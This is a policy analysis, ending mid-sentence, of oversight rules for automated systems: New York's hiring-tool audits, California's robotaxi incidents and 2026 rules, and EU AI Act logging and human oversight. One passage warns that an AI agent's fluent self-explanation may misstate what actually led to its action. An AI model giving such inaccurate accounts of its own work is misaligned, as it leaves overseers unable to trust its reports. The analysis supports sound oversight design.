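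Enforcement may become tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how automated tools affect employees. The hiring law's duties appear unchanged. In August, the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described the same yearly audit, published summary and notice.

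### The employers' and auditors' side

Employers' lawyers objected to the law from the start. Freedberg, Ray and Paretti, writing for the employment law firm Littler, predicted that it would make using a broad range of hiring software "challenging, if not infeasible". They wrote that before DCWP narrowed the definition, and the prediction is hard to judge because so few audits are public. DLA Piper makes a more lasting complaint, that deciding whether a tool falls under the law is "highly fact-specific". A company may not know how much weight its recruiters give a score, especially if each uses it differently.

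Earlier research summarised by Gerchick and colleagues found that auditors have had trouble getting the data they need. Some auditors also worry that the law's loose wording lets bad actors pick favourable data while technically complying. This concern is more credible because admitting it goes against the auditors' commercial interest. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, would gain from stricter enforcement because it conducts these audits, and it produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found. However, its account of the Comptroller's review agrees with DLA Piper's on the main points.

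### When the employer decides whether the law applies

The city could improve the metric and fix some of these problems by requiring auditors to use the employer's real cut-off score, report the uncertainty from missing data, and test for bias by age and disability. These changes would not affect an employer that had decided it needed no audit.

Employers also have an incentive to decide that the law does not apply to them. If they accept that it does, they pay for an audit and may publish evidence against themselves. They can avoid both by giving the score slightly less weight, or merely saying that they do, and they have had little reason to fear an inspection. Knight Capital could not avoid the American market access rule in this way, because the rule applied to any broker trading directly on an exchange, and the exchange could confirm whether a broker did so.

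Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to DCWP, the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place. That would make the audits easier to find and harder to overwrite, but it would still miss employers that never commission one. The city could reach more of those employers by requiring a short filing for every hiring tool, including those an employer considers exempt. The filing would state how much weight the employer gives the tool's output and the reason for any claimed exemption. An employer could lie, but DCWP would have a statement to check against the company's records.

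Other states have different rules. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, covers tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, so an employer could not avoid it just by ranking the interview slightly above the score. It requires notice but no bias audit, although courts may consider an employer's own testing in discrimination cases. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions if it has a discriminatory effect, even if the software counted for less than the interview. Illinois also requires notice but has no yearly audit like New York's, so a rejected applicant who suspects the software of discriminating would have to find evidence elsewhere.

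## Driverless cars in California: remote helpers, stalled fleets and emergency orders

A company needs a permit to run a driverless taxi service in California, so it cannot decide for itself that the rules do not cover it, as a New York employer using hiring software can. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can suspend the permit as a last resort. Two incidents in San Francisco tested the controls that come before suspension. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged an injured pedestrian during a manoeuvre meant to clear the traffic lane. In December 2025 a power cut left cars run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, standing in traffic while requests for human confirmation piled up.

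### From the car's own stop to the regulator

When the software cannot continue a trip, the car stops. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, which the state adopted in April 2026, calls this a minimal risk condition, meaning a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. The definition does not say where the car should stop. Stopping in a parking bay is usually fine, but stopping in a traffic lane may not be, and stopping on railway tracks is dangerous.

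A remote assistant can often get a stopped driverless car going again. From another location, this person looks at data from the car and gives it advice or a new goal, while the software still steers and brakes. A remote driver, who steers and brakes from a distance, needs a separate DMV permit. Waymo calls its assistants "fleet response" agents, according to a news article hosted by LexisNexis. If advice is not enough, the company sends staff to drive the car away or tow it, and police or firefighters may have to move it before the staff arrive.

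The DMV acts on the company's permit, so its orders affect the whole fleet. It normally gives 15 days' written notice before suspending a testing permit, but it must act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", roughly a substantial likelihood of severe injury before it can finish investigating. This emergency power is the closest thing in the field to the shutdown orders now proposed for AI models.

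A car that has made a safe stop may need an answer from a remote assistant before it can move, and it stays where it is if no answer comes. This arrangement works as long as staying put is safe and few cars need help at the same time.

### How a safety manoeuvre dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her. The Cruise car stopped, but its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the car began to pull over with the woman pinned underneath. It dragged her 20 feet (6 metres) and caused severe injuries, Fortune (2024) reported.

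Pulling over makes sense after a minor side impact because it takes the car out of traffic. Here the car had already come to a stable stop, and the woman's injuries got worse because it moved again to find a better place to stop. The manoeuvre also relied on the same mistaken assessment of the scene, so it could not correct the mistake.

A remote assistant had almost no chance to step in, because even at walking pace a car covers 20 feet in about five seconds. A person could have helped only if the car had stayed still until someone looked at the camera images.

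### What Cruise told its regulators

Cruise had records of the crash. Its safety team and contractors took more than 100 photos and videos that night, and one of them photographed a trail of blood on the street, according to Insurance Journal's *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024). Cruise also had a 45-second video of the crash that included the dragging, and it showed or tried to show this video to officials the next day.

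But Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging aloud in these meetings, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct. Cruise published the finding. The law firm said transmission problems "impeded or prevented" regulators from seeing the crucial part of the video, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. Fortune reported that in early communication with some regulators, Cruise had said only that the car stopped after hitting the woman. The company did describe the dragging in its 30-day report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, as the law scholar Smith (2024) notes.

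Cruise left out the part of the accident where the fault lay. An official who heard only that the car had hit a pedestrian thrown in front of it, and had then stopped, would have had little reason to suspect its software. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, according to Luu's summary of the law firm's report. The agency said that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, also suspended Cruise's permission, according to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024).

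Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors and concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to deceive. The review, which Cruise (2024) filed with the utilities commission, was thorough but not an independent audit, because the law firm's clients included Cruise and GM. Smith points out that the report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's. Even if the finding is right, it is little comfort, because a regulator that depends on a company's briefing can miss the main fact about a crash without anyone lying.

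### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the outage affected nearly a third of the city, and the number of dead traffic lights was a main cause of the gridlock. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that police directed traffic by hand at some junctions and that the city's emergency department advised residents to stay at home.

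Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The software sometimes also requests confirmation from a person. On that Saturday, these requests came in a "concentrated spike" and formed a backlog. In a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, Waymo accepted that the delays had added to the congestion. Waymo eventually told its fleet to park and brought the cars back to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive.

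Waymo also said that its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) gives 7,000 as the number of lights the outage knocked out, but Waymo's wording suggests that it was counting crossings, many of them probably at the same junctions. So the cars could usually handle a dark junction. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

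### Why the remote assistants could not keep up

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road, and each sends one request an hour that takes an assistant one minute to answer. That makes 1,000 minutes of work in every hour, and one assistant can do 60 of them:

1,000 cars × 1 request × 1 minute ÷ 60 minutes = 16.7, so 17 assistants

If each car sends ten requests an hour, the same sum gives 166.7, so the company needs 167 assistants.

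These invented figures are minimums, because requests do not arrive evenly. With 17 assistants, who would be busy almost all the time, a car would wait about a minute on average for one to respond. With 20, it would wait only a few seconds. A small reserve is enough on an ordinary day but makes little difference in a blackout.

When the rate rises to ten, each car drives for five minutes, stops, and needs a one-minute answer. If the company still has 17 assistants, they can release 17 cars a minute, so once the backlog has built up, only about 85 cars are moving at any moment. The other 915 are standing still, and each stop lasts about 54 minutes. Three more assistants would raise the number of moving cars to 100.

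Remote assistance is affordable because cars normally need help at different times and for unrelated reasons, such as a delivery van blocking one street or roadworks on another, so a small team can look after a large fleet. But during a power cut, hundreds of cars need help at once, and the company cannot find another 150 trained people in a few minutes. Assistants rushing to clear requests may also start approving them without looking, which is a form of automation bias.

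These delays may lead to more requests for help, because stalled cars cause congestion that puts other cars in unusual situations. The Stanford commentary describes robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so a company may have to free them in the right order, which is hard if its system treats each car separately. The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Remote assistants cannot help a car that has lost its connection, however many are on duty.

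If a company cannot add staff, it can take cars off the road or reduce the number of requests. Waymo took cars off the road on the day, and later announced a software update that gives its cars information about regional power cuts. If the update works by reducing requests, the cars will cross more dark junctions without a person's confirmation. That seems reasonable given how many crossings had gone well, although that figure comes from Waymo.

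Cruise's car should have waited for a person after the collision, because a wrong move at that point can do permanent harm. Collisions are rare enough that requiring cars to wait after every one would add very little to the queue for remote helpers. Whether a car requests help when a mistake would be hard to undo matters more than how often it requests help.

### California's rules in 2026

The DMV's new regulations, approved on 28 April 2026, carry out and extend Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 state law whose main duties took effect on 1 July 2026.

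| Risk | Rule | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless cars enter an emergency scene or get in the way of crews | Emergency geofencing: officials name an area, and the company must tell its fleet within two minutes to leave or avoid it | In force since 1 July 2026 |
| Crews cannot reach anyone able to move a car | The company must answer an emergency phone line, and a voice link in the car, within 30 seconds | In force since 1 July 2026 |
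| A car breaks a traffic law and has no driver to ticket | Police send the company a notice of noncompliance, which it must pass to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it urgent | In force since 1 July 2026 |
| State officials know less about a crash than federal ones, as happened with Cruise | The company must give the DMV the full crash report it sends to NHTSA | In force since 28 April 2026 |
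| Cars stall in traffic and the state has no figures | The company must report each "vehicle immobilization" | First quarterly reports due by 30 September 2026 |
| Too few remote assistants are on duty | The company must explain how it decides how many it needs | Adopted in April 2026 |
| Suspending a permit is too drastic for the problem | The DMV can limit a fleet's size, area, hours or weather conditions | Adopted in April 2026 |

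Most of these requirements were proposed before the blackout. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* shows that the draft the department published in April 2025 already included geofencing and reports of stalled cars. One round of comments on the revised text closed on 18 December 2025, two days before the blackout. The emergency rules respond more to an older complaint. In 2023 the head of San Francisco's fire department, Jeanine Nicholson, opposed the expansion of driverless taxis because they had driven into fire scenes and blocked fire engines.

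Geofencing lets an official name an area by its street address, a junction or coordinates, and one message covers every car in the company's fleet. The company has two minutes to send the instruction to its cars, but that deadline does not apply to clearing the area, and a car stuck in gridlock or cut off from the network cannot comply. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) warns that a company may lose its permit if its cars violate a restriction, depending on the circumstances.

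Cities also need to prepare to use geofencing before an emergency. According to the text of the law on FindLaw, a company has 30 business days to supply the necessary details after an official gives notice of wanting to use it, so a city that first asks on the day of an earthquake could wait six weeks.

The staffing rule comes closest to addressing the failure in the blackout. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies it to commercial fleets as well as test cars. Companies must train assistants for each type of request and explain how they decide the number available. But the rule is weak because it sets no minimum number of assistants and no maximum wait for a stalled car. The 30-second limit protects a firefighter who calls the company. If the same people answer calls and help cars, meeting that limit in a crisis would make the cars wait longer.

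The power to limit a fleet's size may be more useful. In the invented example, 17 assistants can keep up with only about 100 cars at the blackout rate. A regulator could therefore limit a company to a smaller fleet on streets where the company had shown that it could not cope. After the Cruise crash, the DMV stopped all of the company's driverless operations.

### Gaps in the new records

The California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilizations Reporting Template* would have been useful in December 2025. For each incident, a company must report how many minutes the car was stalled, how staff tried to move it, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on railway tracks. The company must also report whether another of its cars was stalled within 50 metres, which would reveal robotaxis blocking one another. Companies that test without a driver report monthly, and those with commercial fleets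 report quarterly, according to the DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026).

But the definition may not cover the most typical kind of stop during the blackout. An immobilisation is a stop in a traffic lane after which someone must retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that waits half an hour for a remote assistant's answer and then drives on by itself does not clearly qualify. The form adds to the uncertainty by listing a remote assistant's command among the ways of moving a car. If companies read the definition narrowly, another blackout could cause long delays that few reports record.

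The crash rules have a similar gap. Each car must store its sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep that data for three years. This minimum does not have to cover what happens after a collision, such as the dragging that led to Cruise's suspension. The DMV may ask for more data, and a company that ignores such a request can lose its permit.

### Objections from companies and emergency services

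During the drafting, companies objected that the geofencing rule went further than the 2024 law, and the DMV changed it to match the law's wording. They also said that the DMV's definition of a remote assistant did not fit industry standards, and that reporting every software disengagement would make real failures hard to find among routine events. The DMV agreed with both points and dropped the old disengagement reports, which it said had given no meaningful insight into safety. It now asks companies to report only failures that stop the system from driving reliably. That seems right to me, since a test driver who takes over out of caution should not have to worry about hurting the company's figures. Someone from the industry said in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* that the final rules gave companies a "clear, workable path".

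Other critics think the state is too lenient. Before the DMV wrote its rules, some pointed out that the 2024 law did not say what would happen to a company that received a notice of noncompliance or failed to report one, according to Land Line, a truckers' magazine. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a company that misses the reporting deadline may lose its permit. The consequences of receiving a notice are still largely unsettled. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company may contest it. Koopman said in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a big company, and that merely keeping count of violations might be enough, but this depends on the DMV acting on the count.

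For emergency services, the larger worry is a disaster in which hundreds of cars stop at once. Axios raised the possibility of stalled robotaxis getting in the way during an earthquake, flood or fire, and Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that companies could handle an earthquake properly. California's rules partly address this. A company applying for a permit must describe how it tests its emergency plans, such as through simulations or dry runs, and what its cars do if they lose their connection. But the company can choose the scenarios, so it could meet the requirement without testing for a citywide power and phone failure.

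## Logging under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets out what logs should be useful for and leaves most of their contents to the provider. Its single article on records has to work for software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or runs inside a medical device, so it is less specific than California's crash-data rule, which specifies one event, a collision, and how many seconds a driverless car's recording must cover. European standards bodies are writing the details, but their work is late, which is one reason the EU postponed the logging duties from August 2026 to December 2027 or later.

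### Which systems must keep logs

The logging duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some qualify because they are part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, and a fault in them could endanger people. Others qualify because Annex III of the Act lists their use. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples. Credit assessment is also on the list, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

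A provider can claim an exemption for a listed use if its system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, including software that scores borrowers from their personal data. Under the amended law, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasons before selling the system, register the system, and give the reasons to any national authority that asks. The company makes the first judgement about its own software, as it does under New York's hiring law, but the EU requires a record that an authority can check.

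The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on these categories by 2 February 2026. They were still in draft in mid-June, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026).

### What the Act requires companies to keep

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help the provider and deployer notice when the system may be creating a risk or has changed substantially. They must also help the provider track the system's performance after sale and the deployer monitor it in daily use. The level of detail must be "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system".

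The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. These logs must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who checked the result. They need not record faces that matched nobody. This protects passers-by, but it may leave investigators unable to find people the system failed to recognise.

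Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to retain the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Banks and other financial institutions keep them with the records that financial law already requires. The provider's instructions must explain, where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. A national authority that gives a reason can ask the provider for access to the logs.

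Technical documentation is a separate duty from logging. The provider must write it before the system goes on sale, keep it up to date, and hold it for ten years after the system reaches the market. It describes how the system should work and why the provider thinks it complies, while a log records what the system did. If someone complains eight months after a decision, the provider must still have the documentation, but the log entry for that decision may have been deleted.

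### A log entry for a refused loan

Suppose a bank uses scoring software from an outside provider, and in March 2028 the software recommends refusing someone a €12,000 loan. The basic log entry contains the time, the application number, a score of 58, the cut-off of 60 and the word "refuse". The applicant, the bank and a regulator might later ask different questions about it.

| Later question | Can the basic entry answer it? | What else someone must have stored |
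| --- | --- | --- |
| When did the software recommend refusal, and how close was the score? | Yes | Nothing |
| Did the software use the right income? | No | The input data and where they came from |
| Does a fault found later in version 3.2 affect this applicant? | No | The model version |
| Did anyone at the bank review the case? | No | The reviewer's actions, with times |
| Would the correct income have changed the result? | No | The inputs, the version and a working copy of that version |
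| Does the software treat some groups unfairly? | No | Results for many applicants, with information about their groups |

Recording the model version matters most when a fault is discovered later. If the bank refuses 400 applications a week, that is 10,400 in six months. Suppose version 3.2 misread some payslips and ran for three of those weeks. If every log entry includes the version, the bank can find the 1,200 refusals it needs to check. Otherwise, staff might work out the dates from installation records, but this fails if two versions ran at the same time, as they did on Knight Capital's servers.

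The logged inputs let the bank repeat the decision. If the log gives the applicant's monthly income as €2,400 but the payslip shows €2,700, the bank can run version 3.2 again with the right figure. If the new score is 63, the bank can see that the mistake changed the outcome. The log also records the human action. If it shows that an employee confirmed the refusal 40 seconds after opening the file, a supervisor has grounds to doubt the review, as the auditor did in the invented example of the benefits office.

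These details may also be stored in different places. The provider's servers may record the model version while the bank's system records the employee's click. Each company must keep the logs it controls, but the retention rules don't require them to make the two sets match. Unless both sets use the same application number, reconstructing one decision could take days.

### How a standard makes the duty testable

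The Act's wording doesn't settle whether the basic entry is "appropriate" for lending, so a regulator could reject a provider's argument that it is. A harmonised standard can settle this, because a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act the standard covers. A provider may use other methods, but it has to explain how they meet the Act's requirements.

The European Commission first asks for a standard from CEN and CENELEC, two European bodies whose members are national standards organisations. Their joint committee on AI drafts the standard, and the national members comment on it in a stage called the enquiry. A formal vote normally follows. The Commission then checks whether the published standard accurately reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*. The presumption of conformity begins only when the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official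 Journal.

The draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, shows how a vague duty can be made testable. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covers how to choose which events to log, when to reassess that choice, and how to store and protect the log. *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, explains that providers choose the events through their risk management.

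At the loan provider, that analysis might find that the software fills in a typical income whenever an applicant leaves the field blank, which could cause wrongful refusals. The provider would then log every substitution. A tester could submit 20 applications without an income and look for 20 entries, each with the time, the application number and the figure used. If the log has fewer, the software fails the test. The phrase "appropriate to the intended purpose" is too vague to test this way.

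The European draft relies on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, for much of its technical content. Adam Leon Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes a division of labour dating from a 1991 agreement: the international committee writes the technical specification, and the European one connects it to the Act. According to VDE's outline of the 2025 draft, ISO/IEC 24970 calls for logging during routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. An error entry should also record what the system did next, such as trying again or switching to a fallback. The ISO/IEC draft includes a sample format but does not require a fixed one. That suits companies with different software, but an authority comparing two lenders may have to convert their logs first.

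### Late standards and a shortened procedure

The Commission first asked for standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). On 14 October 2026 the Commission cited EN 18286, a standard on quality management, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). In late October it was the only harmonised standard in place, and the rest were still in development.

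National bodies voted on the draft international logging standard between November 2025 and February 2026, and it had reached the final draft stage by June. The draft European logging standard entered its enquiry on 28 May 2026, and CEN-CENELEC forecasts publication on 30 May 2027. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to citation. At that pace, the European logging standard would give companies a presumption of compliance from about the start of September 2027, three months before the first of them need it, which leaves little room for delay given the two deadlines already missed.

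To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that an AI standard could skip the formal vote if its enquiry went well. Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. The two bodies also set up a smaller drafting group for the most delayed texts. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that these steps could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

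Under the shortcut, a first edition that does not require lenders to store the model version could become the accepted way to comply, even if a consumer group noticed the omission during the enquiry. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asks the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies do this work.

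### Why a management certificate is not enough

Companies often advertise certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard. It covers how any organisation that provides or uses AI assigns responsibility, sets policies and reviews its own work. A bank could hold the certificate because it has a sound process for deciding what to log, but an inspector would still have to open the log to find out whether the entry for application 58213 includes a model version.

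ISO/IEC 42001 became a European standard in 2026 (iTeh Standards, *Information technology*, 2026), but that did not make it a harmonised standard under the Act. BSI (2026), the British standards body, told companies that existing management standards do not match the Act's list of duties for a provider's quality system. EN 18286 follows that list, so it includes, for example, a strategy for legal compliance. But it deals with the provider's organisation, and the separate logging standard covers the contents of logs.

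The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary guidance that arranges a company's work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. A company can use it to find the risks that its logs should cover, but following it creates no presumption of compliance under European law.

### The move to 2027 and 2028

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed most of the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including the logging and retention duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to apply. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. The duties for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028, a delay of one year.

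The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) states that late standards and late preparations by national authorities had created "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". This is a fair argument. Without standards, a provider would have had to guess what a regulator would accept and might have had to rebuild its software a year later, which small companies can least afford.

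The argument for delay is weaker for logging than for most of the Act. Without an agreed method of measurement, it is hard to say what level of accuracy is "appropriate" for a medical device. But software companies already routinely record the time, the software version, the output and the employee's response, and a provider that did so in 2026 would be unlikely to have to undo it. The EU could have required a short list of basic fields first and postponed the rest. Instead it postponed all of them, so someone wrongly refused a loan in early 2027 may find that no law required the lender's software to keep the evidence, although other record-keeping rules, such as those for banks, can still apply.

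The delay is longer for older systems. A system already on the market on 2 December 2027 comes under the rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A provider therefore has a reason to sell its loan software in November 2027 and change it as little as possible. These older systems do not have to produce the logs in Article 12, which are meant partly to detect substantial changes.

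The amended Act lets the Commission limit product makers' duties, including those on logs, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The amendment also simplifies technical documentation for small and medium-sized firms and for a new class of somewhat larger ones, but does not change the wording of the logging article.

### Privacy and the volume of records

The most informative log entry for a loan decision also contains the applicant's income and debts, and a minute-by-minute record of an employee's work. EU data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. The AI Act does not override that law. A bank that stored every document in case it proved useful could break data protection law while trying to comply with the AI Act, and would lose more data in a theft.

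One answer is to vary the retention period with the risk. The bank could keep every entry for six months, and after that keep only refusals, errors, cases where staff overruled the software, and a random sample of approvals. Without the sample of approvals, nobody could calculate the selection rates for a bias test like New York's.

Comparing groups requires sensitive information, such as ethnicity, that a lender would not normally record. Under the amended Act, providers and deployers may process such data to find and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data would not be adequate. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period ends. The data therefore should not be stored in a permanent log.

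Storage costs little for a system that makes one decision at a time. At 2,000 applications a day and 2 kilobytes an entry, six months of loan logs take up about 720 megabytes. AI agents produce much more log data. Suppose the bank replaces the scoring software with an agent that reads payslips, queries a credit register and writes to employers. If it handles 10,000 tasks a day with 300 steps each, and each step needs 20 kilobytes, the log grows by 60 gigabytes a day. Six months of logs would take up almost 11 terabytes, which would still fit on one large hard drive.

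Reviewing a day's log of 10,000 tasks at one minute each would take 167 hours, the full working day of 21 people. A log that nobody reads is no more useful than Knight's warning emails were. The bank could instead have staff read 100 random tasks a day. If one task in 200 goes wrong in the same way, they have about a 39 percent chance of seeing an example on the first day and will probably find the problem within the week. If only one task that day goes badly wrong, the chance that they read it is 1 percent. Random checks work for recurring faults, but rare ones need an automatic trigger, such as an alert whenever the agent contacts someone outside an approved list.

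### Protecting a log from its owner

A company that has made a mistake may want to change the record of it. The Act requires high-risk systems to resist "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, but the company's own administrators are not third parties, and Article 12 does not mention tampering. The draft European standard has a clause on protecting logs, and VDE's outline of the international draft includes rules on who may read, write or delete them. Such permissions help, but someone always has the highest level of access and could still change the logs.

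A tamper-evident log makes changes visible. The system computes a short fingerprint of each entry and stores it in the next entry. If someone changes entry 500 from "refuse" to "refer to staff", its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in entry 501. A person with control of the whole log could recalculate every later fingerprint, so the bank should also send the latest one to an outside party, perhaps once an hour. An insider could then secretly rewrite only the entries made since the last copy was sent.

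Deleting personal data from the log would break this chain just as tampering would. The bank can avoid this by keeping the applicant's income in a separate file and putting only the income's fingerprint in the log. But a computer could fingerprint every whole-euro figure up to €20,000 in a moment and find the one that matched. The bank therefore combines the income with a long random number before making the fingerprint, and deletes the income and the number when the retention period ends.

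None of this helps if the system wrote a false entry or never logged the event. A test like the one with 20 blank income fields can find missing entries, and an auditor can compare the log with records that someone else holds, such as the credit register's list of queries.

### Recording an action and explaining it

An authentic log may still not explain why the bank refused the applicant. The bank's rerun showed that an extra €300 of income would have raised the score from 58 to 63. The applicant can use this result to correct the figure, but it doesn't show why the model gives income that much weight or whether it should. The Act deals with explanation separately, in Article 13, which requires the provider's instructions to describe any features of the system that help to explain its output.

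Agents make the difference harder to see because they can write fluent explanations of their actions. Such an explanation is also a model output, and it may leave out what actually led to the action. For example, the lending agent might refuse an applicant and write that the income was "unstable". If the log also contains the document it read, the query it sent to the credit register and the reply, a reviewer might discover that the register returned the file of another person with the same name. The log should therefore store what the agent received and did at each step, including which tool it used and whose permission it had. If it passed part of the work to a second agent, both logs need a shared task number. The agent's explanation is also worth keeping, so that reviewers can check it against the other records.

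## Human oversight under the EU AI Act and the evidence on human overseers

A bank's log can show that an employee confirmed a loan refusal after 40 seconds, but it doesn't ensure that the employee had the time, knowledge or authority to decide otherwise. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It applies from the same dates in 2027 and 2028 as the logging duties. The results of research on human overseers are mixed and often discouraging. Overseers miss many of a machine's mistakes and overturn some of its correct decisions, so adding a person can increase the number of errors.

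### What Article 14 requires

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. The amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build a measure into the software, such as a screen that blocks a refusal until someone has opened the applicant's file, or specify one for the deployer to carry out, such as a weekly re-check of a sample of refusals.

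The provider must supply the system in such a way that its overseers can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar

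The item on automation bias is weak because it requires only awareness, and a provider might argue that an on-screen warning is enough.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They remain free to organise their own resources. Neither article specifies how long a review should take, how many cases one person may handle, or what share of errors an overseer should catch.

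Remote biometric identification, such as face matching, has a stricter rule. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each checker accepts 20 percent of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, 4 percent get past both. The benefit shrinks if the second checker can see the first one's answer, or if the same resemblance fools them both.

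EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation. Even without the check, police who run such a search on recorded footage still may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

### Approving, supervising and deciding whether to use a system

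Article 14 allows a human to be in the loop, on the loop or in command, and people in these positions find different mistakes. Suppose a bank receives 2,000 loan applications a day. If an employee must approve every decision and spends three minutes on each, the bank needs 100 hours of work a day, or about 13 people. At 40 seconds each, it needs only three people, so a manager could save money by shortening the reviews.

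When a bank uses software to score applicants, an employee who approves each decision can notice that the software has misread a payslip. A supervisor who monitors the decisions as a whole will not see that payslip, but may notice that refusals have doubled and pause the software. Neither is likely to ask whether the bank should score applicants this way at all. That question is for senior managers, who can drop the system.

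Supervision on the loop can suit some high-risk systems as well as the low-risk ones with which *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) associates it. Some high-risk systems act too quickly or too often for anyone to approve each step, and waiting for approval can cause harm, as it did when Waymo's cars stood in traffic during the San Francisco blackout.

### How review can add errors

Suppose the software makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of them wrong, and one person reviews all 1,000. The reviewer catches 60 percent of the errors and wrongly reverses 5 percent of the correct decisions.

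Errors missed: 20 − (60% × 20) = 8

Correct decisions wrongly reversed: 5% × 980 = 49

Errors after review: 8 + 49 = 57

The reviewer judges most cases correctly, yet the number of errors has almost tripled, because there were 49 correct decisions for every wrong one. Review reduces errors only if

catch rate × share of decisions that are wrong > false reversal rate × share that are correct

With a 60 percent catch rate, the reviewer could wrongly reverse at most 12 of the 980 correct decisions, or about 1.2 percent, before review became useless. Here is what different changes would do:

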